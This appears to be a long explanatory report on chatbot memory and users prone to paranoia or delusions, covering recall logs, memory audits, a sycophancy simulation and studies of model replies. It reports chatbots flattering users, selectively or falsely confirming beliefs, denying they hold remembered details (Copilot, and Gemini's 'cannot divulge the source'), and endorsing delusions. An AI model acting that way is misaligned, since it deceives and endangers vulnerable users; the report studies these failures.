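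With something this rare, even a very accurate method can produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who were well, a hypothetical rate, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. Moore and colleagues encountered false alarms in practice when they had a language model look for messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. It flagged 133, and the researchers agreed with only 82. They advise caution about any proportion that comes from automatic labels of this kind.

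The estimate could also be too low, since some people with delusions hide them or use ChatGPT only for things like recipes. It also combines mania and psychosis, so it can't show how many users had persecutory beliefs, or whether these were more common among users with memory switched on.

### Did the memory update cause a wave of cases?

Many people who have been through these crises, or watched a relative go through one, blame the April 2025 update. The timing is suggestive, but it has several other possible explanations.

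The first is that OpenAI made another change to ChatGPT in late April, about two weeks after the memory update. It released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "glazing" users too much. The timing of a marriage that broke down in May would fit either change. The two changes could also have worked together, since a flattering model that remembers more about a user has more to flatter them about.

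Some of the trouble also began before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. People have since attributed this feeling of being understood to the April update. ChatGPT already had saved memories in March, so the emails are stronger evidence against the update as a cause than against memory in general.

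Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep for three hours and spend the rest of the night typing to it. By the time their family notices, the chatbot has stored a great deal about them, and its memory looks like the cause of a crisis that began before the heavy use.

Some of the matches could be coincidence. If crises were spread evenly over a year, and a family counted anything in the three months after the update as a match, a quarter of families would find one by chance. Among 200 families, those 50 would be more likely than the other 150 to mention the update's date to a reporter.

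The same few people also appear repeatedly in the evidence. James and Brooks told their stories to several news organisations and now help to moderate the Human Line, a support group with around 200 members. Moore and colleagues got some of their chat histories through the same group. A reader could easily count one person three times, from a news story, a documentary and a study.

OpenAI could test the timing argument much better than anyone outside the company. Paying subscribers got the expanded memory almost two months before free users got a lighter version. If memory was responsible, signs of psychosis should have risen among subscribers first and among free users in June, whereas if it was flattery, both groups should have changed in late April. Subscribers may differ from free users in other ways, so the company would need to compare each group with its own earlier figures. It could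 also look separately at people who had turned memory off.

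## Letting users see what is remembered and why it was used

The woman in the restaurant example had forgotten telling the chatbot about her hearing. If her own message from eight months earlier had appeared beside its answer, she might never have wondered who was watching her. A product can show users what it remembers when it saves a detail, when they open the settings, or when it uses the detail in an answer. The timing matters because users who don't know about the settings page won't find reassurance there.

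### What users can see now

The table covers personal accounts and draws mainly on the two companies' own pages.

| Control | What the user learns | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when saving | The system has just kept a detail | "Memory updated", for saved memories | A notice for sensitive topics, if the user lets Claude save them |
| Editable list | Which details the system holds | Saved memories, in the older version | Topics |
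| Readable profile | The overall picture the system has built | Memory summary | A summary for each project |
| Source line | Some of the details behind an answer | Sources | Searches of old chats, shown in the conversation |
| Full recall log | Every stored detail behind an answer, and its origin | None described | None described |
| Temporary chat | This chat won't add to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory switched off for one chat |
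| Deletion | The detail has left the list | Yes | Yes |

A notice that a detail has been saved appears just after the user types it, but this only works if the chatbot saves the detail at a clear moment. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's newer memory as a background process that combines information from many chats, so the user may not be there when it adds something. Claude saves details during the chat, which, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, removes the pause at the end when a user might have decided not to keep the conversation.

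A source line appears when a surprised user is most likely to need it. In 2025, an interviewee complained to Zhang and colleagues that ChatGPT announced new memories but "won't tell you which memory was used". ChatGPT now provides some of this information. Past chats began to appear as sources for paying subscribers in January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a broader version reached all consumer plans in May. Depending on the source, users can open the old chat, correct a saved memory or mark a source as irrelevant.

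Temporary chats can also surprise users. In 2024, OpenAI told users that these chats "won't use memory". Users now choose before starting a temporary chat whether it can draw on existing memories, and they can't change this once it starts. Someone who learned the old rule could leave personalisation on, see the chatbot mention an old illness and conclude that the privacy setting was a lie. Anthropic says that when a user switches memory off for a single chat, Claude neither uses nor adds to memory in that chat.

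Users might not realise that OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, even though ChatGPT no longer uses those memories to personalise answers.

Gemini also has temporary chats, and Copilot has a page for managing memories. When Jarin and colleagues followed Google's instructions for deleting all of Gemini's memories, the option was missing from their accounts, so they deleted the chats through the activity page. A worried user who found the option missing might suspect it was more than an ordinary fault.

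### One entry in a recall log

A recall log is a record that shows users which stored details went into an answer and where each one came from. For the remark about the woman's ear, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detail used | You are deaf in your left ear |
| Date told | 12 March, 9.40 pm |
| Original message | "I'm deaf in my left ear, so is stereo pointless?" (opens the chat "Headphones for the train") |
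| Reason for use | Matched your question about a group lunch |
| Action | Delete this memory and the original message |

The link matters most because it restores the explanation she had ruled out, "I must have told it." She can read her own words and the questions about headphones around them. The date shows her that the chatbot can carry a detail from one session to another, and eight months is long enough that she could plausibly have forgotten mentioning it. The entry gives her evidence that the memory feature exists and that she mentioned her ear, both of which she doubted in the earlier Bayesian example.

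If a user suspects that her manager arranged the chatbot's seating advice as a hint, she can check the reason the memory was used and see that the advice followed from her own question about lunch. The delete button lets her act on an ordinary privacy concern, such as a colleague seeing her screen.

The system should record why it used a memory instead of asking the model to explain its answer. Xu and colleagues recommend this because models can give plausible reasons that don't reflect how they produced an answer. "Matched your question about a group lunch" is a fact about the search that the system can record. "I wanted you to feel comfortable" would be an explanation the model made up afterwards, and it would also make the chatbot sound more like a person who had been thinking about the user.

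Some remembered details are inferred, so there is no original message to show the user. The teacher never typed his plan to leave, so the entry for it would need to say "Inferred from two chats" and link to his questions about pensions and jobs for physics graduates. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted to know what a system had inferred and be able to delete it, and another wanted to see how confident the system was. A summary built from dozens of chats is harder to trace, but the system could at least link to the few that contributed most.

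A log could also help the man who thinks his neighbour is filming him. When the chatbot advises him not to mention his holiday, the entry would read "You told me about your neighbour on 6 May." He would then see that the advice is based on his own claim, which gives him a reason not to treat it as independent support for his suspicion.

### How much the settings leave out

A log is useful only if it matches what the system does. The November 2026 FORGETMENOT audit by Jarin and colleagues is the best test so far of whether existing controls meet this standard. The researchers tested the four chatbots discussed earlier and Replika, an AI companion. After deleting the chats but not the memories, they looked for the 83 kinds of detail by reading the settings page, asking a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each detail separately.

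| Chatbot | Details in settings | Details given in reply to the general question | Details given in reply to specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the 83 details than the settings did, and 19 points more than the general question did. OpenAI's help page suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but in the audit this produced an even shorter list than the settings. Claude named only five details, although its settings listed 21. A chatbot's summary is therefore a poor way to find out what it has stored.

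Even a specific question can get a false answer. When the researchers asked Copilot for one invented person's date of birth, it denied having it, then revealed it in reply to a different kind of prompt. Most people would call this a bug, but a frightened user could reasonably say that the chatbot had lied.

Copilot's settings did show 33 details after the researchers pasted in text containing words such as "remember". This suggests that the settings page mainly lists details from text that Copilot treats as a request to save them, and leaves out details it picks up unprompted. Those unprompted details are probably the ones that surprise users most.

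Direct questions were also an unreliable way to check whether details had been deleted. Gemini revealed no deleted details from ordinary chats when asked directly, but it revealed them in 2.9% of its answers to less direct prompts, such as urgent demands or tasks that required the information. Copilot did so in 13.7% of its answers to the less direct prompts.

The audit can't show why these gaps exist. Some hidden details may have been left over from deleted chats that the companies had not yet cleared, and OpenAI says its summary is incomplete. The tests used free accounts and ended in July 2026, before Anthropic introduced Claude's editable topics and while OpenAI was still rolling out its new memory system. Paid accounts and current versions may behave differently.

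### What people want a chatbot to forget

Xu and colleagues collected the 179 incidents in their October 2026 paper by surveying 146 American adults. Three researchers read the first 30 incidents separately and agreed on a set of categories, which they refined as two of them worked through the rest. The final taxonomy has 15 categories of information.

Some of these concerns are familiar from privacy law, such as health, finances, and political or religious beliefs. Others are less familiar, including shame, loneliness, low self-esteem, and tense relationships with people outside the family. The woman's hearing loss would fit under health, and the teacher's plan to leave his job would fit under career-sensitive information. The study can't show how common each concern is, because it recruited only people who had already wanted a chatbot to forget something.

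Some participants had disclosed more than they intended while drunk, upset or short of sleep. People in these states may also be less likely to remember what they typed, so a link to the original message would be especially useful to them later, though it could be embarrassing to read.

The researchers then built a prototype called FENCE, which applies rules the user chooses about what to save. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and a version with ordinary memory controls, using the same invented scenario. With the ordinary controls, only three of the 15 found the memory page without help, even though the task was to deal with information they didn't want kept. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

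One participant asked the chatbot to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The chatbot said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible higher up in the chat. "I don't believe it," the participant said. This distrust wasn't paranoid, because the chatbot's answer conflicted with what was on the screen. Most people in this position may never open a log of what the chatbot remembers if it is only available on a settings page.

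### Whether seeing a source builds trust

FENCE shows a banner above the message box that names the kind of sensitive information it has detected and explains whether the conversation will enter memory. Twelve of the 15 participants rated its memory behaviour as easier to understand than the ordinary version's, and ten gave it a higher trust score. The median trust score rose from 3 to 4. But FENCE also stopped sensitive conversations from entering memory, so it's unclear from this trial how much the explanation alone improved the ratings.

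According to Xu and colleagues, people in Yan, Fischer and Clos's 2025 pilot study, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy*, rated a chatbot with memory more favourably when they could see what it remembered than when they couldn't. This supports showing users the memory, though a pilot can't establish how large or reliable the effect is.

No published experiment appears to test source lines or recall logs with people who have paranoia. Xu and colleagues didn't measure suspiciousness. For people who already think a company is persecuting them, the case for a log rests on the reasoning about source and forgetting, and it could go wrong in several ways.

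### When a record might make things worse

A dated list of private details looks a lot like a file that an investigator might keep. Someone who opens it for the first time and finds forty entries about their health, marriage and moods may feel more watched than before. Willison, who complained about ChatGPT's memory "dossier", reacted quite differently to Claude's first memory feature, which showed each search of old chats as it happened. Willison objected mainly to material that entered the context unseen. But Willison is an experienced software developer, and a frightened person may react to the same display with alarm. A product can reduce the risk by showing only the entry behind the current answer and keeping the complete list a click away, since hiding the list would not reduce what the company stores.

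Checking can also become a habit. Suppose the man who fears his neighbour reads the log every night, finds nothing new and decides that he is safe because he checks. In Freeman's model, this would be a safety-seeking behaviour, which would keep him from learning that nothing would happen if he didn't look. Some people in the survey by Xu and colleagues had repeatedly deleted information or told a chatbot to forget it, and still weren't sure it was gone. They had no recall log, so removing logs would not end this kind of checking. People would have to ask the chatbot instead, and its answers are less reliable. A log could still make the habit easier, particularly if it sends alerts or displays a running count.

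The most serious danger is probably an incomplete log. If the woman checks the log after the remark about her ear and finds nothing about it, the ordinary explanation looks even weaker. A mismatch between the memory summary and the list of saved memories can have a similar effect. Deltarune raised a concern about this kind of difference in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Someone replied that the two serve different purposes, and acknowledged that it could feel concerning if the summary included information missing from the list.

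A company can warn that its log is incomplete, as OpenAI does for Sources. This is honest, but a suspicious reader can imagine almost anything in the missing part. It would be better for software to record every stored detail when the system adds it to the model's context. The model can't draw on stored details any other way, so the log would cover all the details it received.

Even this log could not show which details influenced the wording. If the system added ten memories and the answer used only one, the log would still list all ten, and the woman might wonder why a lunch recommendation involved her divorce. Shortening the list would make it look less like a dossier but give her more reason to suspect that something was being hidden. A product could show the most likely source first and label the others "available but possibly not used".

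None of this will persuade someone who thinks the company writes the log to deceive them. A link to an old message helps a little, because the user may be able to check it against something the company doesn't control. The woman could compare the message's date with the receipt for her headphones. Outside audits can also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose all the information about a user that can affect later answers. But a person with a fixed delusion can decide that the receipt is forged and the auditors are part of the deception. A log is more likely to help someone who is still unsure.

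### When a warning isn't enough

A rational person who knows about a chatbot's bias can still come to believe something false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this by simulating conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule.

To apply their model to the man and his neighbour, suppose that nobody is filming him and that he starts out 50% sure that somebody is. Each round has four steps:

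1. He states an opinion, chosen in proportion to his belief. If he is 70% sure of the filming, there is a 70% chance that he says it is happening.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π, the chatbot answers sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion he just gave, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
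4. He updates his belief and the next round begins.

A fact that points to filming is 1.5 times as likely if the filming is real as if it is not (0.6 / 0.4). If he assumes the chatbot is impartial, each such fact multiplies his odds by 1.5, and each fact against filming divides them by 1.5. He passes 99% certainty once he has heard twelve more facts for the filming than against it, which multiplies his odds by about 130 (1.5 to the power of 12).

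The researchers varied π from 0 (an impartial chatbot) to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened at π = 0, but it was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened to half of the users.

They then tried two remedies. The first stopped the chatbot from inventing facts. Fewer users became certain of the falsehood, but the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Only 40% of the facts suggest filming, but when the chatbot has two to choose from, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one does, and a sycophantic chatbot can always pick that one.

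The second remedy was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. They didn't know how often it was (π), so they had to estimate this together with the truth about the filming. The warning helped a great deal, but from π = 0.1 to π = 0.5, users still became certain of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π, this happened less often because the flattery was easier to detect. Using both remedies together didn't solve the problem either. Informed users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than to one that invented facts, probably because bias is harder to detect when the facts are true but carefully chosen.

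These results don't mean that a recall log would fail. The warning in the simulation was general, so users had to work out for themselves whether it applied to a particular answer, whereas a log entry gives the source of a specific detail. The simulation also concerns belief that builds up over many rounds, but the woman's suspicion came from a single remark that she couldn't explain. Finally, the simulated user learns about the world only through the chatbot, while a real user can ask a friend or check things directly.

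A notice that reads only "Answers may use your memories" is much closer to the simulated warning. It would probably help some people, but the woman would still have to guess whether the remark about her ear used a memory. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as the best case, so they would expect real users to be at least as easy to mislead.

Their result about selected truths applies more directly to memory. Suppose the man's log correctly states that he reported a camera in May. If the system never retrieves his later message that what he took for a camera was a bird feeder, every entry he reads will be accurate, but the log will still support his belief that his neighbour is filming him.

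## What a chatbot should save and how it should answer a suspicious user

If a chatbot saves a user's suspicion as a fact, its recall log will later present that suspicion to the user as a fact. Designers therefore have to think about what the chatbot saves and how it answers when the subject comes up again.

### Three ways to store one suspicion

When a user types "My neighbour is filming me", the chatbot could save that as a fact, save it as something the user said on that date, or save nothing.

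| What the system saves | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| "User's neighbour is filming him" | If it is true, he doesn't have to explain it again | Later answers may repeat it as though somebody had confirmed it |
| "On 6 May, user said his neighbour was filming him" | Later answers can treat it as something he said | The model may ignore the words "user said" |
| Nothing | The suspicion can't return through a saved memory | Someone who really is being filmed has to start again every time |

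The dated report seems the best default because it is true whether or not the neighbour has a camera. If the man writes two weeks later that the camera was a bird feeder, the system can correct the record by storing a second report and giving it priority. No published experiment appears to have tested how often models would treat a memory labelled "user said" as a claim rather than a fact.

A chatbot can probably store the source and date of each memory. In a late-2025 discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage, a commenter described text that Gemini had produced about its own memory, in which each entry contained a fact, a quotation from the user's message and a date. The commenter couldn't get Gemini to produce the text again, and models can invent such text, so this is weak evidence about how Gemini works.

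The system should phrase everything it saves in the same way. If one note reads "User has a dog" and the next reads "User claims her former husband is following her", a stalking victim who opens her settings will see that the second note casts doubt on her account.

Saving nothing can also harm her. Suppose she mentions her former husband in June and asks for a running app in August. Without the dated report in its context, the chatbot might recommend an app that publishes her route to strangers instead of one that hides it.

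The worst choice would be to save a judgement, such as "User has paranoid beliefs about her former husband". If the user later found a tracker in her car, the chatbot might treat it as another symptom. Models can also be very bad at this judgement. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four open models could assess whether simulated users were delusional. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were distressed but not delusional, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. Both are small models, and larger ones may do better, but no model can verify from text alone who is parked outside the user's house.

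### How long to keep it

Some details about a user stay true for years, but a suspicion may last only an evening. One user told Guo and colleagues that their AI companion still brought up a cold they'd had weeks earlier. Another said of a passing mood, "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

A system could delete a reported suspicion after, for example, 30 days unless the user mentions it again. This would help someone with a passing worry. It would do less for someone with a fixed delusion, who might mention it every day and so keep delaying the deletion. The chatbot's own mentions should not delay it, or the system could keep the note even after the user stopped raising the suspicion. Users should be able to keep a note for longer, since a stalking victim may need her reports for a court hearing a year later.

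A suspicion can also remain in memory past its expiry date if the system records it as a personality trait. One of Guo and colleagues' participants complained of being treated as "introverted" in every situation. A user profile might likewise still describe the man as "distrustful of his neighbours" long after the system had deleted the report about the camera. The label could affect later answers, and he would find it much harder to trace.

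### Leaving out sensitive topics

Claude doesn't save sensitive topics by default, but it might still save this suspicion, because an accusation against a neighbour doesn't clearly belong to any of the topics Anthropic lists. The accusation would count as health information only if the system classified it as a symptom. Otherwise, it is a detail about someone in the user's life, and Claude normally remembers such details.

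A simpler rule would be to save accusations against private individuals only when the user asks. This treats the man and the stalking victim alike, without diagnosing either. However, the victim would need to know she can ask. Claude's handling of sensitive topics offers a model. The first time Claude declines to save a sensitive detail, it shows a notice that lets the user allow it. If the user declines, or turns the setting off later, Claude removes any sensitive items it has already saved.

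### Switching recall off in a crisis

If a user seems to be losing touch with reality, the system could stop adding personal memories to the context. This would keep an old suspicion out of the conversation, but it would also remove useful warning signs from earlier conversations. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models used the history to intervene.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to keep warning signs separately, in "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. If these are relative improvements, 52% could mean a rise from 20%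 to about 30%, or from 50% to 76%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

This work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not yet delusions themselves. A similar system for delusions could switch off the note about the neighbour and keep a note that the man said he hadn't slept for three nights. But if he couldn't read the second note, the company really would be keeping a secret record about him.

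A sudden loss of the chatbot's memory could frighten him too, because he might think someone had tampered with his account. The chatbot should tell him plainly, "I'm not using your saved memories in this chat," and show him how to turn them back on.

### When to bring something up

Several of the users of companion chatbots whom Guo and colleagues interviewed preferred a chatbot that continued from past conversations without announcing that it remembered them. One liked it when a role-play character put the user's hand in his pocket without comment, as he had done before. Another valued explicit reminders when the conversation was meant to revisit the past.

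The timing of recall mattered as much as its accuracy. In one role play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user's remembered fear of thunder. In *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a Tom's Guide reviewer made a similar complaint about unprompted recall and left the feature off, but kept ChatGPT's memory on.

Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a stored detail, the model checks that it is still true, that the user would allow this use, that it improves the answer, that this is a good moment, and that it supports the conclusion the model is drawing. The model then ignores the detail, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks first. For the woman with the hearing loss, the model could silently use the detail by recommending a quiet restaurant. It could also ask first, "Is there anything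 about the seating I should take into account?" This question wouldn't reveal her hearing loss to a colleague looking at her screen.

The researchers tested Reconsider on 80 invented situations. Five models answered each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with a few brief rules, giving 400 pairs of answers. Two other models judged the pairs without being told which answer used Reconsider. One chose the Reconsider answer in 36.5% of pairs and the brief-rules answer in 21.3%. For the other, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. The rest were ties.

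In one situation, a user who had just finished an exam wanted to celebrate. With the brief rules, DeepSeek brought up the user's sleeplessness and worries about "possibly failing" again by suggesting the user put them aside. With Reconsider, it suggested a good meal or a film.

This is fairly weak evidence for the memory rules themselves. Reconsider had a clear advantage with both judges only for Gemini and DeepSeek. In a smaller test with two models, its lead shrank to 5.6 and 7.5 percentage points when it was compared with a version that kept the general advice about conversation but dropped the advice about memory. No human users have rated the answers.

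### Natural recall and suspicious users

A suspicious user needs to know how the chatbot learned a personal detail, and this conflicts with the preference for natural recall. "Sit at the left end of the table, so that everyone is on the side of your good ear" sounds natural, but it made the woman wonder who was watching her. "You told me in March that you're deaf in your left ear, so sit at the left end" is clumsier, but it tells her how the chatbot knows about her hearing without her having to ask.

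A product can satisfy both kinds of user by keeping the chatbot's sentence natural and putting the source of the remembered detail on a line beneath it, as a recall log would. Someone who is enjoying the conversation can ignore the line. The chatbot could also name the source in the sentence itself when the user has probably forgotten sharing the detail, for instance because they mentioned it only once, many months ago. A setting could let users choose to have the source named this way every time the chatbot recalls something.

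The chatbot should also include a source line when it uses a memory without mentioning it. If it recommended only quiet restaurants for a month, the woman might eventually notice the pattern but have no particular remark to ask about. Guo and colleagues also warn that a user who tells a companion not to mention something hasn't given it permission to use the information covertly.

### "How do you know that? Who told you?"

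Suppose the woman asks the chatbot this straight after the remark about her ear. It could answer in at least four ways.

| Kind of answer | Example | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "I don't have any information about your hearing." | It is lying, because its remark is still on the screen |
| Vague | "I try to make my suggestions as helpful as I can." | It is avoiding the question |
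| Playful | "A little bird told me!" | Somebody told it |
| Accurate | "You did, on 12 March, when you asked about headphones. I have a saved memory that you're deaf in your left ear. Would you like to see that chat or delete the memory?" | She told it herself, and she can check |

The denial is the most harmful answer because the chatbot itself contradicts the ordinary explanation. The playful answer would amuse many people, but someone with ideas of reference could take it as a hint about an informant.

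The chatbot's answer should include only claims supported by the information it has. It should not tell the user "Nobody else can see this," because the company may store chats and allow staff to review some of them. If the user found that out later, she would have a good reason to distrust everything else the chatbot had told her.

Gemini gave one user a denial of this kind in late 2025. According to *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, a summary of a post by a developer called JakaJancar, Gemini ended an ordinary technical answer by mentioning that the developer had used a tool called Alembic. It then denied having access to personal information, but the developer opened the "Show thinking" panel and found text showing that it did. As quoted in the Hacker News discussion, the text included the words "cannot divulge the source of my knowledge".

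The developer's headline accused Gemini of "covering it up", though the developer later wrote that this wasn't meant as an accusation against Google. Other commenters suspected a badly worded instruction, and pointed out that a model's displayed reasoning doesn't reliably show what it is doing. A frightened user might not think of these sensible explanations. Google says Gemini can show users when it has used their personal context.

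An instruction meant to stop a chatbot from bringing up personal details awkwardly could easily lead it to deny having them. In *Memory don't work*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted what looked like ChatGPT's instructions for using a profile, which allowed the model to acknowledge the profile only when a request was directly related to it. Nobody has verified the quotation. If a company uses such a rule, it should add an exception for users who ask where a detail came from.

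A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company adds to the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which tells the model to check which tools it has before saying that it has no access to memory or past conversations, a rule that should prevent some false denials.

### When the chatbot doesn't know the source

A model's context may include the note "User is deaf in left ear" without any record of where it came from. The model shouldn't guess the source, because a wrong answer such as "You mentioned it last week" would do the same damage as an incomplete log.

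"I don't know how I know that" would be honest but alarming. A better answer would be, "This is in a saved note, but the note doesn't include the source. It may come from an old chat, a connected account or someone else who uses this account. I can search your old chats, or you can delete the note." This tells the user what the system found, gives ordinary explanations and offers a way to check them.

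If there is no note because the model inferred something from the current conversation, it can point to the message it used. If it can find neither a note nor a message, it should tell the user that it may have guessed.

Saving each detail as a dated report would prevent many of these problems, because the system could then fill in the source automatically.

### Sympathy without agreement

The man with the neighbour is a harder case because he already believes someone is watching him. One evening he writes, "He's moved the camera again. I can't sleep."

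If a user says he is being filmed, replying "That's a terrible invasion of your privacy" is sympathetic, but it accepts that the filming is real. Replying "Nobody is filming you" may be wrong, and he will probably stop listening. Clinicians who treat psychosis aim for what Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging how the experience feels without agreeing with or reinforcing the delusion, and steering the person towards coping, safety and professional help. Psychiatrists in acute care ask what the patient believes and how it affects them, but they question the belief cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship.

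A chatbot could answer, "That sounds exhausting, especially if you don't feel safe at home. I can't tell from here whether he's filming you. Could someone you trust come round tomorrow and look at it with you? How long have you been sleeping badly?"

This answer also works if the neighbour does have a camera, since the friend will see it. It is safer than suggesting that he watch the window and keep notes. That advice could help a stalking victim prepare a police report, but it could make a man with a delusion more watchful. The chatbot can also use its memory without treating the filming as a fact, for example by saying, "You told me about this in May as well, so it's been worrying you for a while."

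### Recognising distress and failing to act

*Lost in Delusion* tested whether models respond to distress in this way when the user also has a delusion. The researchers created 30 fictional users based on 40 real cases and had a language model play them. In each 16-turn conversation, the user became more distressed, and in the last four turns they disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others. Each user had two versions with the same distress, only one of which had a delusion. The study produced 4,200 conversations with six models.

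When the researchers asked the models to assess the user's distress during the last four turns, the models rated it as moderate in 94–100% of turns without a delusion and 88–99% of turns with one. But some models directed the user to help much less often when there was a delusion. OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2% of these turns without a delusion and 8.3% with one. The researchers call this difference between recognising distress and acting on it a recognition-intervention gap.

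The gap didn't affect every model. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user had a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for the three smaller models. Although both rarely confirmed delusions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5 in the example exchanges.

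Aquilina and colleagues found that long runs of accepting the user's premises correlated with fewer interventions in delusional conversations (−0.44) but slightly more in other conversations (0.26). Runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer interventions in both. This suggests that a chatbot should be especially careful about accepting premises, though too much validation may also keep it from helping.

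The researchers then tried to improve the four weaker models. The models confirmed delusions less often when asked to assess whether the user was delusional and then write themselves advice on how to reply, but not when asked to assess distress before replying. Asking them to summarise the conversation before replying cut the odds of an intervention by 39%, and they also tended to confirm delusions more. A user profile is a kind of summary too, so it might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test summaries carried over from earlier sessions.

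None of the simulated users had persecutory delusions. The simulated users with psychosis in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) came closer, because they were inclined to see threats. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, concerning behaviour was most severe with users who had psychosis or mania. It increased as conversations went on, and intervening early reduced it. This supports correcting the answer about the neighbour in May rather than in July.

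### Real conversations with newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm and had newer models reply to the users' messages. A judge model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours. The table shows how often some of the models behaved in ways linked to delusions, such as endorsing them, and how often they discouraged users from harming themselves or others.

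| Model | Delusion-linked replies | Discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B rarely supported delusions but almost never discouraged harm, so staying neutral about a belief isn't enough. Newer models weren't always better, as GPT-4o gave delusion-linked replies about 50% of the time, much more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

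Adding 350 earlier messages also raised the rate of failure to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. This differs from the results for the safer models in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, perhaps because real conversations wander more than ones scripted to show a decline.

The researchers chose excerpts that were harmful, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chats. That choice also helps explain why GPT-4o did better in the test than the original chatbots, most of which were GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues suggest that memory from other conversations could be another reason, since the original chatbots may have used it and the test didn't. If so, tests without memory could make chatbots look safer than they are.

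### What the companies say

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in the company's own tests, work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic thinks this is partly because newer models are better at acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them.

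Anthropic's April 2026 prompt comes close to non-collusive empathy. If Claude notices signs of psychosis or mania, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs, share its concerns openly and perhaps suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. It also shouldn't mistake reasonable disagreement for a loss of touch with reality, an instruction that gives some protection to a stalking victim who insists she is right.

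The published prompt doesn't contain all of Claude's instructions about memory. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt. Claude replied that the rule was in a separate block of instructions and that its notes on the memory system were in another. If that is right, outsiders can read how Anthropic wants Claude to respond to a delusion, but can't check whether Claude is told to treat a saved note such as "User's neighbour is filming him" as a report or as a fact.

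## Helping someone who believes a chatbot is watching them

People read some of what users type to ChatGPT. If a clinician reassures a frightened patient that nobody does, and the patient looks it up, the patient will have good reason to distrust the clinician. The rules described here are OpenAI's, mainly for users in the United States. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and other companies have their own rules, so a clinician should check those for the product the patient uses.

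### What OpenAI keeps and who can see it

A patient who says of a chatbot company, "They still have what I deleted," could be right. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It also deletes temporary chats within 30 days. But it can keep deleted data longer for safety or legal reasons, such as a subpoena. If a user has allowed OpenAI to train models on their chats, it can also keep a copy separated from their account. In 2025, OpenAI had to explain to users how a court order in a lawsuit by The New York Times affected their data.

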